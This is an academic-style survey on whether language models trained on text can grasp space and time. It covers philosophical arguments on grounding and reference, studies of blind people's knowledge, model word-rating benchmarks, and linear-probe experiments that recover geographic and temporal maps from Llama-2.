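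Time seems easier than space. A pure thinker that can observe its own thoughts could notice that they come one after another, and Chalmers suggests that it could get a concept of time from this, perhaps even the experiential one. In his slides for the original talk, *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), he lists "now" and "before" among the concepts a pure thinker could plausibly have, and "tall" and "large" among those it couldn't. He is more cautious in the published version, where he makes the concept of time depend on introspection. Even with introspection, the thinker would learn only the order of its thoughts and not how long they took, so it could understand "earlier" without knowing how long an hour is.

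How much these limits matter for general intelligence depends on which part of the concept people use in their work. An architect can check whether a sofa will fit through a door by measuring and calculating, which takes only the structural part, or by eye, which takes the perceptual part. A mind with only the structural part would have to calculate, and would need someone to give it the measurements.

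### What language adds

Language models take in and produce text, so they aren't pure thinkers. Chalmers compares them to a *pure thinker/talker*, a pure thinker that can also understand and produce language. He asks how far a mind could get with language and no other senses, without claiming that current models are thinker/talkers.

A mind without senses could still learn a lot about the world through language. A pure thinker has no connection to Barack Obama, so it arguably can't think about him in particular. A thinker/talker can do so after reading "Obama is from Hawaii" and a few similar sentences, just as people can think about someone they have only read about. It can also learn scientific laws and historical facts by being told them.

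Text can also teach a system without senses about spatial structure. Chalmers's example is a huge collection of questions and answers about the New York subway, such as how to get from 8th Street to City Hall (three stops downtown on the N, R or W line). The simplest explanation of thousands of consistent answers like this is that there is a network of stations, and a system could work out the network and what the station names stand for at the same time. It would then know which stations are next to each other without knowing what a platform looks like.

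Chalmers compares a thinker/talker's grasp of sensory words to that of Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary can talk knowledgeably about red things by relying on people who can see them. A thinker/talker would understand "red" in this partial way, and arguably "tall" and "across" as well.

The boundary between text and the senses is also less clear than it looks. An image file is a list of numbers, and someone could type those numbers into a text-only model. Chalmers tentatively suggests that a model that processed them well enough would, in a way, be sensing. This matters less for models trained on ordinary human writing, which rarely includes images written out as numbers.

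### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Chalmers's thinker/talker can think about Obama only if its word "Obama" refers to him. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) explain how a word could refer to someone its user has had no contact with. Suppose ants crawling through sand happen to leave a track that spells "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants haven't said anything. Now suppose Luke, a logic student, reads the same sentence in a one-line article and sends it in a text message. His statement is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, but it is still about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke's word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing Luke believes about him is wrong.

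The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained cases like this by the history of the word. Luke got the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano, and the ants are not part of any such chain. Speakers can also defer to experts, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm". Place names work the same way. A person who has only heard of Timbuktu, and wrongly thinks it is in Asia, is wrong about Timbuktu, not some other city.

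A language model's training text comes from the same chains. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of experience is no special obstacle to reference, and that what matters is whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, which they leave open. The most serious doubt is whether models have the necessary intentions, since a word may refer only if the speaker means to use it as others do. A small child has that intention without being able to describe it, and Mandelkern and Linzen warn against setting a higher standard for models. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that people can intend to refer to something without knowing its nature, so Luke's ignorance doesn't show that his word would refer if he had no intentions. This objection seems right about Luke, but it shifts the question from senses to intentions, and it would also apply to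 a robot with cameras.

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. If Izzy somehow learned to write sensible messages, most people would accept that his word "Peano" referred to the mathematician. The example is less convincing for words about space and time. Izzy presumably sees letters side by side on the screen and waits for replies, so he has a little experience of space and time, which a language model lacks.

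People can also refer to a place without knowing where it is. Someone who thinks Timbuktu is in Asia still refers to Timbuktu, but would look for it on the wrong continent. If models' words refer, their statements about places and dates can be true or false, which factual knowledge requires, but it doesn't follow that the models represent where anything is.

### The vector grounding problem

A community of speakers might give the printed word "Paris" its reference even if nothing inside the model was about Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors inside a model represent anything beyond patterns in language. They call this the *vector grounding problem*, a version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem for networks that calculate with lists of numbers.

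Coelho Mollo and Millière published the final version of their argument in February 2026. It keeps the two requirements for referential grounding, a causal link to the thing referred to and a history that gives the model's internal state its function. Both come from existing theories of representation. A causal link alone isn't enough because representations can be mistaken. A floor plan that shows the window on the wrong wall is mistaken because its function is to show the room. Smoke carries information about fire but has no such function, so smoke without a fire isn't a mistake.

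Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training a model to give accurate answers can give its internal states the function of carrying information about the world, because training keeps the states whose information helps the model answer accurately. They suggest, more tentatively, that training to predict text may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where a model predicts the next move better if it keeps track of the pieces.

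Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that sensory data alone would not solve the problem. Suppose implants recorded everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do from birth, and a network learned to predict the next five seconds of the recordings. This network would have far more information about space and time than a language model, but it too would have learned from records of other people's contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the two systems differ only in how much information they get, because neither has direct contact with the world. If they are right, a model that passively watches video also learns at second hand, so critics who object to text for that reason would have to object to video too.

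The part of the account about human feedback is open to question. People who rank a model's answers reward what they believe, and they can't check everything. If nobody looks up the distance between two villages, training favours a distance that sounds right, and it is unclear whether the function of the model's states is to be accurate or to be convincing. Automatic checks against a map would avoid this. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that only a link to things in the world can solve the grounding problem, but argues that it remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* defends the more modest view that any reference a model has is derivative. Things in the world shape what people do, which shapes what they write, and the writing shapes the model's numbers.

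Even a model that meets both conditions might not represent what people represent. In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states could have partly "alien" contents, because its training rewards different things from a human life. For example, a state that researchers read as the distance between two cities might instead track how often trains run between them. The two would usually agree, but not for neighbouring towns with no railway.

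### Does the chain have to end in the same head?

Harnad replied to the first version of this argument in *Vector Grounding?* (2023). He estimates that someone with about 1,000 directly grounded words could learn the rest of the dictionary from definitions. For Harnad, a word is directly grounded when a person can recognise and handle the things it stands for, and he insists that grounding can't be "indirect all the way down".

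Harnad answers the objection that people blind from birth can learn a great deal about colour from sighted people. He argues that they ground what they learn in their own experience of touch, sound and movement, not in the experience of the sighted, and that this gives them enough words to understand the explanations. A language model has no such words to start from. In *Language Writ Large*, he compares GPT-4 to a dictionary, whose definitions depend on the grounding of the people who wrote it. On his view, a reader can gain a grounded word from the model's explanation even though the word remains ungrounded for the model.

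Like Harnad, Coelho Mollo and Millière think the chain has to end in contact with the world, since they trace it back to people who perceive and act. They disagree with him about whether that contact can be someone else's or has to be the learner's own. Part of the dispute is also about the word "grounding". Harnad says Coelho Mollo and Millière were discussing something other than what he had meant by it, and they don't claim that a model with grounded states understands anything.

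If grounding means being able to recognise and handle things, a text-only model lacks it, because it can't see a window or walk to one. But that doesn't explain why the model should fail at anything else. Harnad finds ChatGPT's abilities surprising given what he thinks it lacks, and he looks for the explanation in regularities of language that appear only at a very large scale. His condition for grounding is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will reason about a room that someone describes to it.

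### What experience of space and time might involve

An account of concepts and reference doesn't cover what it is like to be somewhere or to wait. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that space and time are "forms of intuition", the structure in which a human mind receives anything at all, rather than something people learn from what they perceive. We perceive things outside us as arranged in space, and we experience everything, including our own thoughts, as happening in time. Kant pointed out that we can imagine an empty space but can't imagine there being no space. He also thought we can't know whether other thinking beings share these forms, so his theory doesn't settle what an artificial mind would need.

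William James, the American psychologist, was interested in how long the present feels. He thought that it is not a "knife-edge" but a "saddle-back", wide enough to look from it a little way into the past and the future. When someone says "afterwards", the listener still seems to hear the first syllable as the last one arrives. The philosopher Edmund Husserl described the same structure as an impression of what is happening now, a holding on to what has just happened, and an expectation of what is about to. James contrasted this with a mind like the spark of a glow-worm, which would light up only the point it was on. (Both descriptions appear in Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*.)

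Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, asks which of these pictures would suit a chatbot of early 2024, without images, tools or memory between conversations. Such a system produces each token in a separate computation. The computer could stop after any token, do something else for a year, and then continue without changing the answer. A brain can't stop like this because it has to keep up with events around it, such as a pan about to boil over.

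Shanahan thinks the chatbot's experience, if it has any, need not be like the glow-worm's, limited to one token at a time. Each computation uses the conversation so far to predict what comes next, so information about the past and the future is present at every step. The design therefore doesn't rule out an experience with James's structure.

This works for order but not for duration. The network uses all the earlier tokens at once and distinguishes them by position, so it receives the past as positions in a sequence. A sentence from ten seconds ago and one from last week can be next to each other in that sequence. If such a system had a felt present, its length would be a number of tokens rather than seconds.

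A chatbot also has nothing that corresponds to waiting. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a model as alternating between an active state, in which it generates a reply, and a standby state of "temporal isolation" that lasts until the user responds. If one user answers after ten seconds and another sends the same words after a week, the model gets the same tokens unless the surrounding software adds the time. Standby differs from sleep, because a sleeper's brain stays active and the sleeper wakes up to signs that time has passed, such as hunger or daylight.

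Felt space is even harder to find in a text-only model. A person experiences space from a body, with some things near and others behind. Text has a before and an after, but nothing in it is on the model's left or within its reach. A multimodal model at least receives images taken from a point of view. Chalmers thinks it is far from obvious that such images give the model sensory experience, partly because that depends on whether language models are conscious at all.

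### Whether models feel anything, and whether it matters

Nobody knows whether any of these systems have experience. Researchers lack data, and they also disagree about what makes a system conscious. Many accept computational functionalism, roughly the view that how a system's information processing is organised determines whether it is conscious. If they are right, a computer could be conscious. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, classify 14 challenges to this view or to consciousness in digital machines. Some of the challenges, if correct, would make machine consciousness impossible, while others would only make it unlikely or show that something besides computation matters. Campero, Shiller and colleagues disagree among themselves about how good the challenges are.

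One of the 14 is about physical time. An algorithm, as usually defined, specifies which state follows which, but not how long each step takes. If only the order of states matters for consciousness, a year's pause between two tokens would not change what the model experienced. If consciousness also requires processes to run at a certain speed or in step with each other, a model could perform the right computation without being conscious. Campero and colleagues note that this second view breaks with the letter of computational functionalism but arguably not with its spirit. Shanahan doubts that these are factual questions. He hopes that people will agree on how to talk about such systems after living with them and learning how they work.

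There are good reasons to think that ability often doesn't depend on experience, which makes the uncertainty a less serious problem for predicting what models can do. When Mary leaves her black-and-white room and sees red for the first time, she gains an experience and a concept. But Chalmers doubts that seeing red would let a perfect reasoner in her position answer any new questions. It might make some questions easier for an ordinary person, so experience could still help a thinker with limited powers. In slides for a debate, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), he distinguishes *behaving* as if one understands from *experiencing* as if one does, and says that current models may do the first without the second.

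Harnad, who is sure that GPT-4 feels nothing, similarly argues that even if a robot could do everything a person can do in the world, nobody could explain why it would also need to feel. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects that they say they can't see, so even humans can locate things in space without the experience of seeing them. They do this much less well than people with normal sight, however, which may mean that experience helps or only that the damage also destroyed some of the visual processing.

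James offers the strongest support for the other side. He granted that a glow-worm mind might make sensible speeches and rational decisions, but he doubted that it could manage "a very highly developed practical life", because it would act without ever having a view of the grounds for its choices. Such a mind lacks information as much as experience, and a model's context window can contain the grounds for its choices whether or not the model feels anything.

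## How much do people and models learn about the physical world from words alone?

Psychologists can study how much people learn from words by testing people born without one sense, who learn about what it detects mainly from what others say. The philosopher John Locke expected such people to learn very little this way. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) describes his example of a blind person who learns that marigolds are yellow and takes "yellow" to mean their texture. In the 1930s, some educational psychologists called blind people's use of visual words "verbalisms" because they thought the words meant nothing to the speaker. Critics now make much the same argument about language models' use of words.

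### Words for seeing

In a 1985 book, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a girl blind from birth. When someone told the four-year-old to look, she held out her hands. When asked to stop her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. She also knew that sighted people could perceive colours and she could not. Landau and Gleitman suggested that children work out the meanings of verbs like "look" and "see" partly from grammar. English speakers say "look at" but not "see at", and "I see that it's raining" but not "I look that it's raining".

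In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) asked 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to each rate how similar about 2,000 pairs of verbs were in meaning. They then compared each group's average ratings with those of another 266 sighted people, using a correlation in which 1 means that two sets of ratings rank the pairs identically and 0 means that they are unrelated. For verbs of looking, such as "peek" and "stare", the correlation was 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group. For verbs of light, such as "glow" and "sparkle", it was 0.93 for the blind group and 0.91 for the sighted group. The blind participants distinguished quick looks from long ones and steady lights from flickering ones, just as sighted people do.

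Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that blind people know only which verbs of seeing tend to occur together in other people's speech. They point out that similarity ratings predict how people do on other tasks, such as sorting things into categories, and that blind people also define these verbs well and use them sensibly. Blind and sighted people also use the same brain regions to reason about sentences with these verbs. A language model can match people on the first two points, but not on the use of brain regions. So anyone who accepts good definitions as evidence that a blind person understands "peek" needs a further reason to reject them as evidence that a model does.

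### Colour, size and shape

Blind people's knowledge of colour is the closest human parallel to learning from text alone, because nothing a person can hear or touch resembles colour. When asked which colours are alike, some blind adults give answers that match the colour wheel, with orange between red and yellow, while others give very different answers.

For *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Kim and colleagues gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards with animal names in Braille or print, and asked them to order the animals by size. The two groups' average orders were nearly identical, but individual blind participants made fewer distinctions. Their agreement with an order produced by 35 other sighted people was 50%, compared with 81% for the sighted participants. For height, the figures were 30% and 62%. For example, both groups put elephants and rhinos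 above bears and cows, but only the sighted group put bears above cows.

Participants also sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The correlation between the blind and sighted groups was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, but the blind participants formed no such groups.

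This is surprising because colour was the feature sighted people found easiest to describe. If blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known colours best. Kim and colleagues conclude that they mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. This fails for colour because animals of the same colour, such as pandas and killer whales, can have little else in common.

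The result gives some support to Browning and LeCun's suspicion that people leave out what everyone can see. Sighted people rarely need to say that elephants are grey. But a language model has a big advantage because it learns from encyclopaedias and children's books as well as ordinary conversation. Models trained only on text can give the colours of common objects. Text also contains indirect clues. *Learning about color from language* used the statistics of word use to predict which adjectives blind and sighted people associate with each colour. Most of the information came from words that rarely appear together but often appear alongside the same other words.

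Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of the same shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. On average, a blind person's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted person's. GPT-4's answers had a correlation of about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Blind participants often reasoned from an object's purpose, saying for instance that a children's book needs colours to hold a child's attention. GPT-4 gave similar reasons, but its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. This illustrates why a model's reports of experience are poor evidence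 that it has any.

### Space, movement and Helen Keller

Kelli also took part in the best-known study of how a blind child understands spatial layout, which Landau, Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke published in 1981. When she was two and a half, the researchers walked her from one object in a room to each of several others. She could then find her own way between two of those others along a route she had never taken, which required combining the distances and angles of her earlier walks. She evidently had an internal map of the room and could track her position on it. The study therefore shows that a sense of space doesn't depend on sight. But she built her map by walking, not from a description, so the study didn't test whether words alone are enough.

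Studies of movement provide similar evidence. In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported that people born with missing or severely shortened arms could recognise, predict and remember other people's arm movements about as well as anyone else, though they had never been able to make the movements themselves. This counts against the idea that understanding an action requires re-enacting it with one's own motor system. But these people had been watching arms all their lives, so the finding doesn't show that people can learn about movement from words alone.

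Helen Keller, who earned a university degree and wrote several books, is often cited as evidence that language can replace the senses, but she is weak evidence for it. She could see and hear until an illness at the age of 19 months, and afterwards she kept her other senses and could move around. Her breakthrough with language came at the age of six, when her teacher Anne Sullivan spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other. She learned the word by connecting it with a sensation, which is how Harnad thinks a person's first words have to be learned. Her later writing does show how much someone can build on a small sensory base.

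Blind people's knowledge of colour shows that words can convey a good deal about something a person has never sensed. But studies of people can't show whether words could convey space and time from nothing, because no human being lacks all experience of them. Blind children reach for things, bump into furniture and wait for dinner. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* also notes that the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language in people born blind, which may give them extra capacity for learning from speech.

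### How models rate words

Language models are a better test of words alone, provided that they have trained only on text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models from 2023 with human ratings of about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 raters. They covered 18 dimensions in three groups:

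- Seven did not ask directly about the senses or movement: how pleasant, exciting, controllable, large, masculine or feminine, concrete and easy to imagine the thing is.
- Six asked how far people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body.
- Five asked how far people experience it by moving the legs, hands and arms, mouth, torso or rest of the head.

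The models at first answered the second and third groups of questions that they had no body, so the researchers reworded the questions to ask to what extent *human beings* experience each thing. The ratings therefore measure factual knowledge about human experience, and a model could do well without having any experience itself.

All four models matched people best on the first group. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives figures for the two OpenAI models. The median correlation with human ratings on the first group was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. On the sensory and movement dimensions together, it was 0.35 and 0.57. The correlation for pleasantness was above 0.9 for both models, while for leg movement it was 0.38 and 0.58.

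In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues also asked whether a model agrees with one person as well as two people agree with each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the first group of dimensions, they found no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement, and all six of those involved GPT-4. But the OpenAI models agreed with individual people about how large things are at least as well as people agreed with each other, so Browning and LeCun's boxes and pens are not a serious problem for them.

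### Did images make the difference?

Xu and colleagues treat GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM as text-only models, and GPT-4 and Gemini as models also trained on images. The later models improved most on dimensions closely related to sight. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for how visual a thing is, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy it is to imagine. How closely a dimension was related to sight explained about 70% of the variation in improvement for the OpenAI pair and 26% for the Google pair.

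This fits the idea that images supply what text lacks, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues say they couldn't isolate the cause. It's also unclear whether GPT-4 should count as a model trained on images, since Hauptman and colleagues used a version from the same period and described it as trained only on text. The best reason to doubt that images made the difference is that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4 in Xu and colleagues' follow-up test.

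Newer results support this. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to 14 dimensions, such as colour, sound and time, and compared the ratings with a human panel's averages. The table shows the correlations for some of the models.

| Model | Input | Five senses-related dimensions | Self-motion | Space, quantity and time |
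|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | text and images | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | text and images | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | text and images | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | text | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | text | −0.16 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 8B | text | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | text and images | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Neither Llama model had trained on images, but the large one's sensory ratings were good, while the small one's were useless. The text-only Qwen model did much better than its counterpart with vision. The two Qwen models may differ in other ways too, but training on images was neither necessary for good sensory ratings nor enough to guarantee them. The gap that Xu and colleagues found for the senses in 2023 looks mostly like a limit of the models of that time.

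Scores for movement, by contrast, are low and don't reliably improve with model size. The best, 0.69, came from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B. It would be surprising if that model captured movement better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the low scores may partly reflect different interpretations of an unusual question. But Xu and colleagues asked about movement in a different way and also found it to be the weakest area. They suggest that people may seldom write about how they move, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

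Models' scores for space, quantity and time are also fairly low, but people don't fully agree about these either. Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that ratings from two separate panels of people would correlate at only about 0.75 on space, the lowest of the 14 dimensions, compared with 0.96 on visual form. A model's score of around 0.6 is therefore closer to human level than it looks.

### What comes to mind

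The main experiments in *The Grounding Gap* concern abstract words such as "justice". Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same 21 models for the first four properties or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave the example "hug, friends, joy, sun" for "sympathy". Another model sorted the answers into four categories: things people sense or do, feelings and other inner states, social situations, and purely verbal associations. The researchers then measured whether the models used each category for the same words as people did.

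The models' answers mostly didn't match people's. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an average correlation of 0.38 with the human answers, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. Verbal associations made up 26% of people's answers but 45% of GPT-5.4's, while feelings and inner states made up 32.5% of people's answers but only 13.5% of GPT-5.4's. The original participants answered in German, which might make the comparison unfair, but a second experiment using data from a separate human study had almost the same result. The best model scored 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people.

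Asking the models for more answers didn't close the gap, and neither did telling them to answer like an ordinary person. Vision didn't help either in the two cases Chlapanis and colleagues could compare, where the text-only models scored slightly higher than the versions with vision. Two models did better before they were trained as assistants (0.45 instead of 0.36 in one case), so that training seems to cause some of the gap, but not most of it.

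The models could often recognise the connections they failed to mention. On 93 words used in both tasks, their ratings reached 78% of the highest score possible given how much people disagree, but their lists of properties reached only 32%.

Chlapanis and colleagues looked for the same information inside two small Gemma models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features that are easier to interpret. They gave the models sentences with the last word missing and picked out features that became active just before words of a particular kind, such as words for emotions. They then checked whether those features were also more active for nouns that people had rated highly on the matching dimension. For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with the human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Artificially increasing a feature's activity also changed what the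 model wrote. Increasing the social feature, for example, raised the share of social properties in its output by 14.7 percentage points.

The model's features matched people's ratings least well for space, quantity and time. One of the best matches for time, with a correlation of 0.37, seemed to respond to advantages and setbacks rather than to time. However, the ratings measure how strongly people associate a noun with time, and a model could encode when things happened without having a feature that tracks these ratings. Linear probes for dates and places are a more direct test.

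The models in this paper fairly often mentioned things people sense or do, and they left out feelings most, so it is easy to read too much into the title. The experiments also measured how closely the models' associations resemble people's, not how well the models think. If general intelligence required human-like associations, we would expect more capable models to score higher. They didn't do so reliably, and the small Qwen3 8B beat every leading model in the study.

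### Is language itself the source of human-like intelligence?

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that language may be a large part of what makes human thought powerful, whereas most critics assume it captures only a little of what people learn through their senses. Few people could invent number words, but children learn them easily along with the rest of their language. People who lack number words struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even if they live among others who count. A vocabulary contains thousands of ready-made ideas like this, developed over many generations. On this view, a system that learns to predict text well enough must also learn a compressed model of the world as people see and describe it.

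Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning, even though they can see and move normally. So a body is not enough for a fully developed sense of space, and words seem to supply part of it. Adults who lose language after a stroke can also do worse on reasoning tests that involve no words, and they may find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are alike in being red.

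The main objection comes from brain scans like those Tenenbaum cites, in which language areas are not active when people do arithmetic or work out what someone else is thinking. Lupyan and colleagues reply that someone can learn a skill through language and later use it without language. This seems right, so the scans can't show how people acquired their abilities. But the reply also makes the theory harder to test on adults. As a better test, Lupyan and colleagues propose comparing AI systems trained on language with systems trained only on other data. They predict that the systems trained without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds.

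Large text-only models can predict quite accurately people's ratings of how strongly words are connected with colours, sounds and textures. They do much less well on movement, where neither more text nor larger models have clearly helped. This may be because people often teach movements by demonstration, such as by tying a shoelace slowly for a child, and so put less about them into words.

Lupyan and colleagues also acknowledge that models need vastly more language than people do. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. Kelli used "look" sensibly at age four. She may have learned faster because she had a body, or because human brains are better at learning from small amounts of data. We can't tell which by comparing her with a language model.

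## Do models trained on text form internal maps of places and dates?

To test whether a model contains anything arranged like a map, researchers examine its internal activity while it processes a name, since correct answers about places don't show that it does. Much of this work uses Llama-2, a family of text-only models that Meta released in 2023. Its weights are public, so anyone can record its internal activity, which outsiders can't do with the leading closed models of 2026.

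### Reading coordinates from a network

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2. They ran nearly 40,000 place names through the model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. For each name, they saved the activations at the last token, when the model had processed the whole name. They then looked for a single set of weights that would turn any place's activations into its latitude and longitude.

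This is a linear probe, and they fitted it by a method called ridge regression:

Ŵ = argmin_W ( ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² ) = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Each row of A holds the activations for one place, and the same row of Y holds its true latitude and longitude. W is a table of possible weights, so AW contains the probe's predictions. The double bars with a 2 mean the sum of the squares of all the entries, so the first term is the total squared error. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without this penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit accidental patterns in its training examples. Ŵ is the W that makes the sum of the two terms smallest. On the right, Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and the power −1 means the matrix inverse. For dates, Y has one column instead of two.

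Suppose a network had only one activation per place, which was −1 for Cairo, 0 for Rome and 1 for Oslo. Their latitudes are about 30, 42 and 60 degrees, or −14, −2 and 16 relative to the average of 44. Then AᵀA is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and AᵀY is 14 + 0 + 16 = 30. With λ set to 1, the weight is 30 / (2 + 1) = 10. If the activation for Paris is 0.5, the probe predicts 44 + 0.5 × 10 = 49 degrees, which is about right. These activations are invented, so the match isn't evidence about real models. The test for a real model is whether one set of weights works for thousands of places that weren't used to fit it.

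Gurnee and Tegmark scored their probes on such places using R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average. They built three sets of places and three sets of dates, and tested versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

A place's name can reveal where it is, as "Iowa's Dallas County" does. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore measured how well the same places and dates can be predicted from spelling alone, using counts of short letter sequences and no language model. The table's last column shows those scores.

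| Dataset | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
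| News headlines, by publication date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Larger models did better on every dataset. For the world and the United States, the probes recovered much more than could be recovered from spelling alone, so Llama-2 may have had a map of the world. For New York City, even the largest model's score was within the margin of error of the spelling score, so these results are not evidence that it had a map of the city.

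The scores rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off, which suggests that the model works out a place's location as it processes the name. Probes that could fit curved relationships did hardly any better than linear ones. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (November 2026) extends the method from names to descriptions of places, and finds that models tuned to give coordinates have the most precise location information in their later layers.

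### Why writing contains a map

Writers tend to mention nearby places together. A guide to Lyon is more likely to mention Grenoble than Osaka, so how often two place names appear together is indirect evidence of the distance between them. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used such patterns to recover the rough relative positions of cities. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of the fictional Middle-earth.

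Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, turned this idea into a mathematical theory. They assume that

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j).

P(i) is how often name i appears, P(i, j) is how often i and j appear close together, and C depends only on the distance between them. If Ohio and Indiana each appeared in one passage in 100, they would appear together by chance in one passage in 10,000. If they actually appeared together in five in 10,000, C would be 5 at that distance, and it should be about the same for any other two states equally far apart.

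From this assumption, Karkada and colleagues prove what a simple word-embedding model will learn. Such a model gives each word one fixed vector, based on the words that appear near it. The vectors for place names vary in waves across the map. The strongest waves change slowly (one might be high in the east and low in the west), and weaker waves add finer detail. A linear probe can combine the waves to approximate a coordinate, and it becomes more accurate as it uses more of them. Months form a circle, because December is next to January, while historical years form an open curve. The proof covers only word embeddings, but the researchers found similar shapes inside large language models.

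The pattern is also hard to erase. When Karkada and colleagues removed all counts of two months appearing together from Wikipedia's word statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words carried the information, since "ski" appears more often with December and "beach" with August. This partly answers Browning and LeCun's worry that writers leave out what their readers already know, because a fact such as Ohio being next to Indiana can affect which words appear together even if nobody states it.

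If the layout is this widespread in language, researchers should be able to recover it without training a probe on thousands of examples. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (September 2026) did this in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, using only output embeddings, the vectors that commercial models return for a piece of text. They took a few pairs of texts from opposite ends of a period, subtracted the early vector from the late one in each pair, and added up the differences to get a direction. They then ranked every other text by how closely its vector pointed in that direction.

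Researchers used three pairs to rank US State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 by date. The correlation with the true order was 0.79 for one model and 0.59 for another. With two pairs of places, a Google model's embeddings gave correlations of 0.62 for latitude and 0.80 for longitude. The embeddings placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because "statue" and "liberty" are common words or because the statue has replicas elsewhere.

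On news articles from 2020 to 2025, the method could order days that fell between its example dates but could not reliably order days before or after them. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects gradual changes in what people write about rather than a general axis of time. A historian can date a letter in the same way, from the events and fashions it mentions.

### A map or a list of countries

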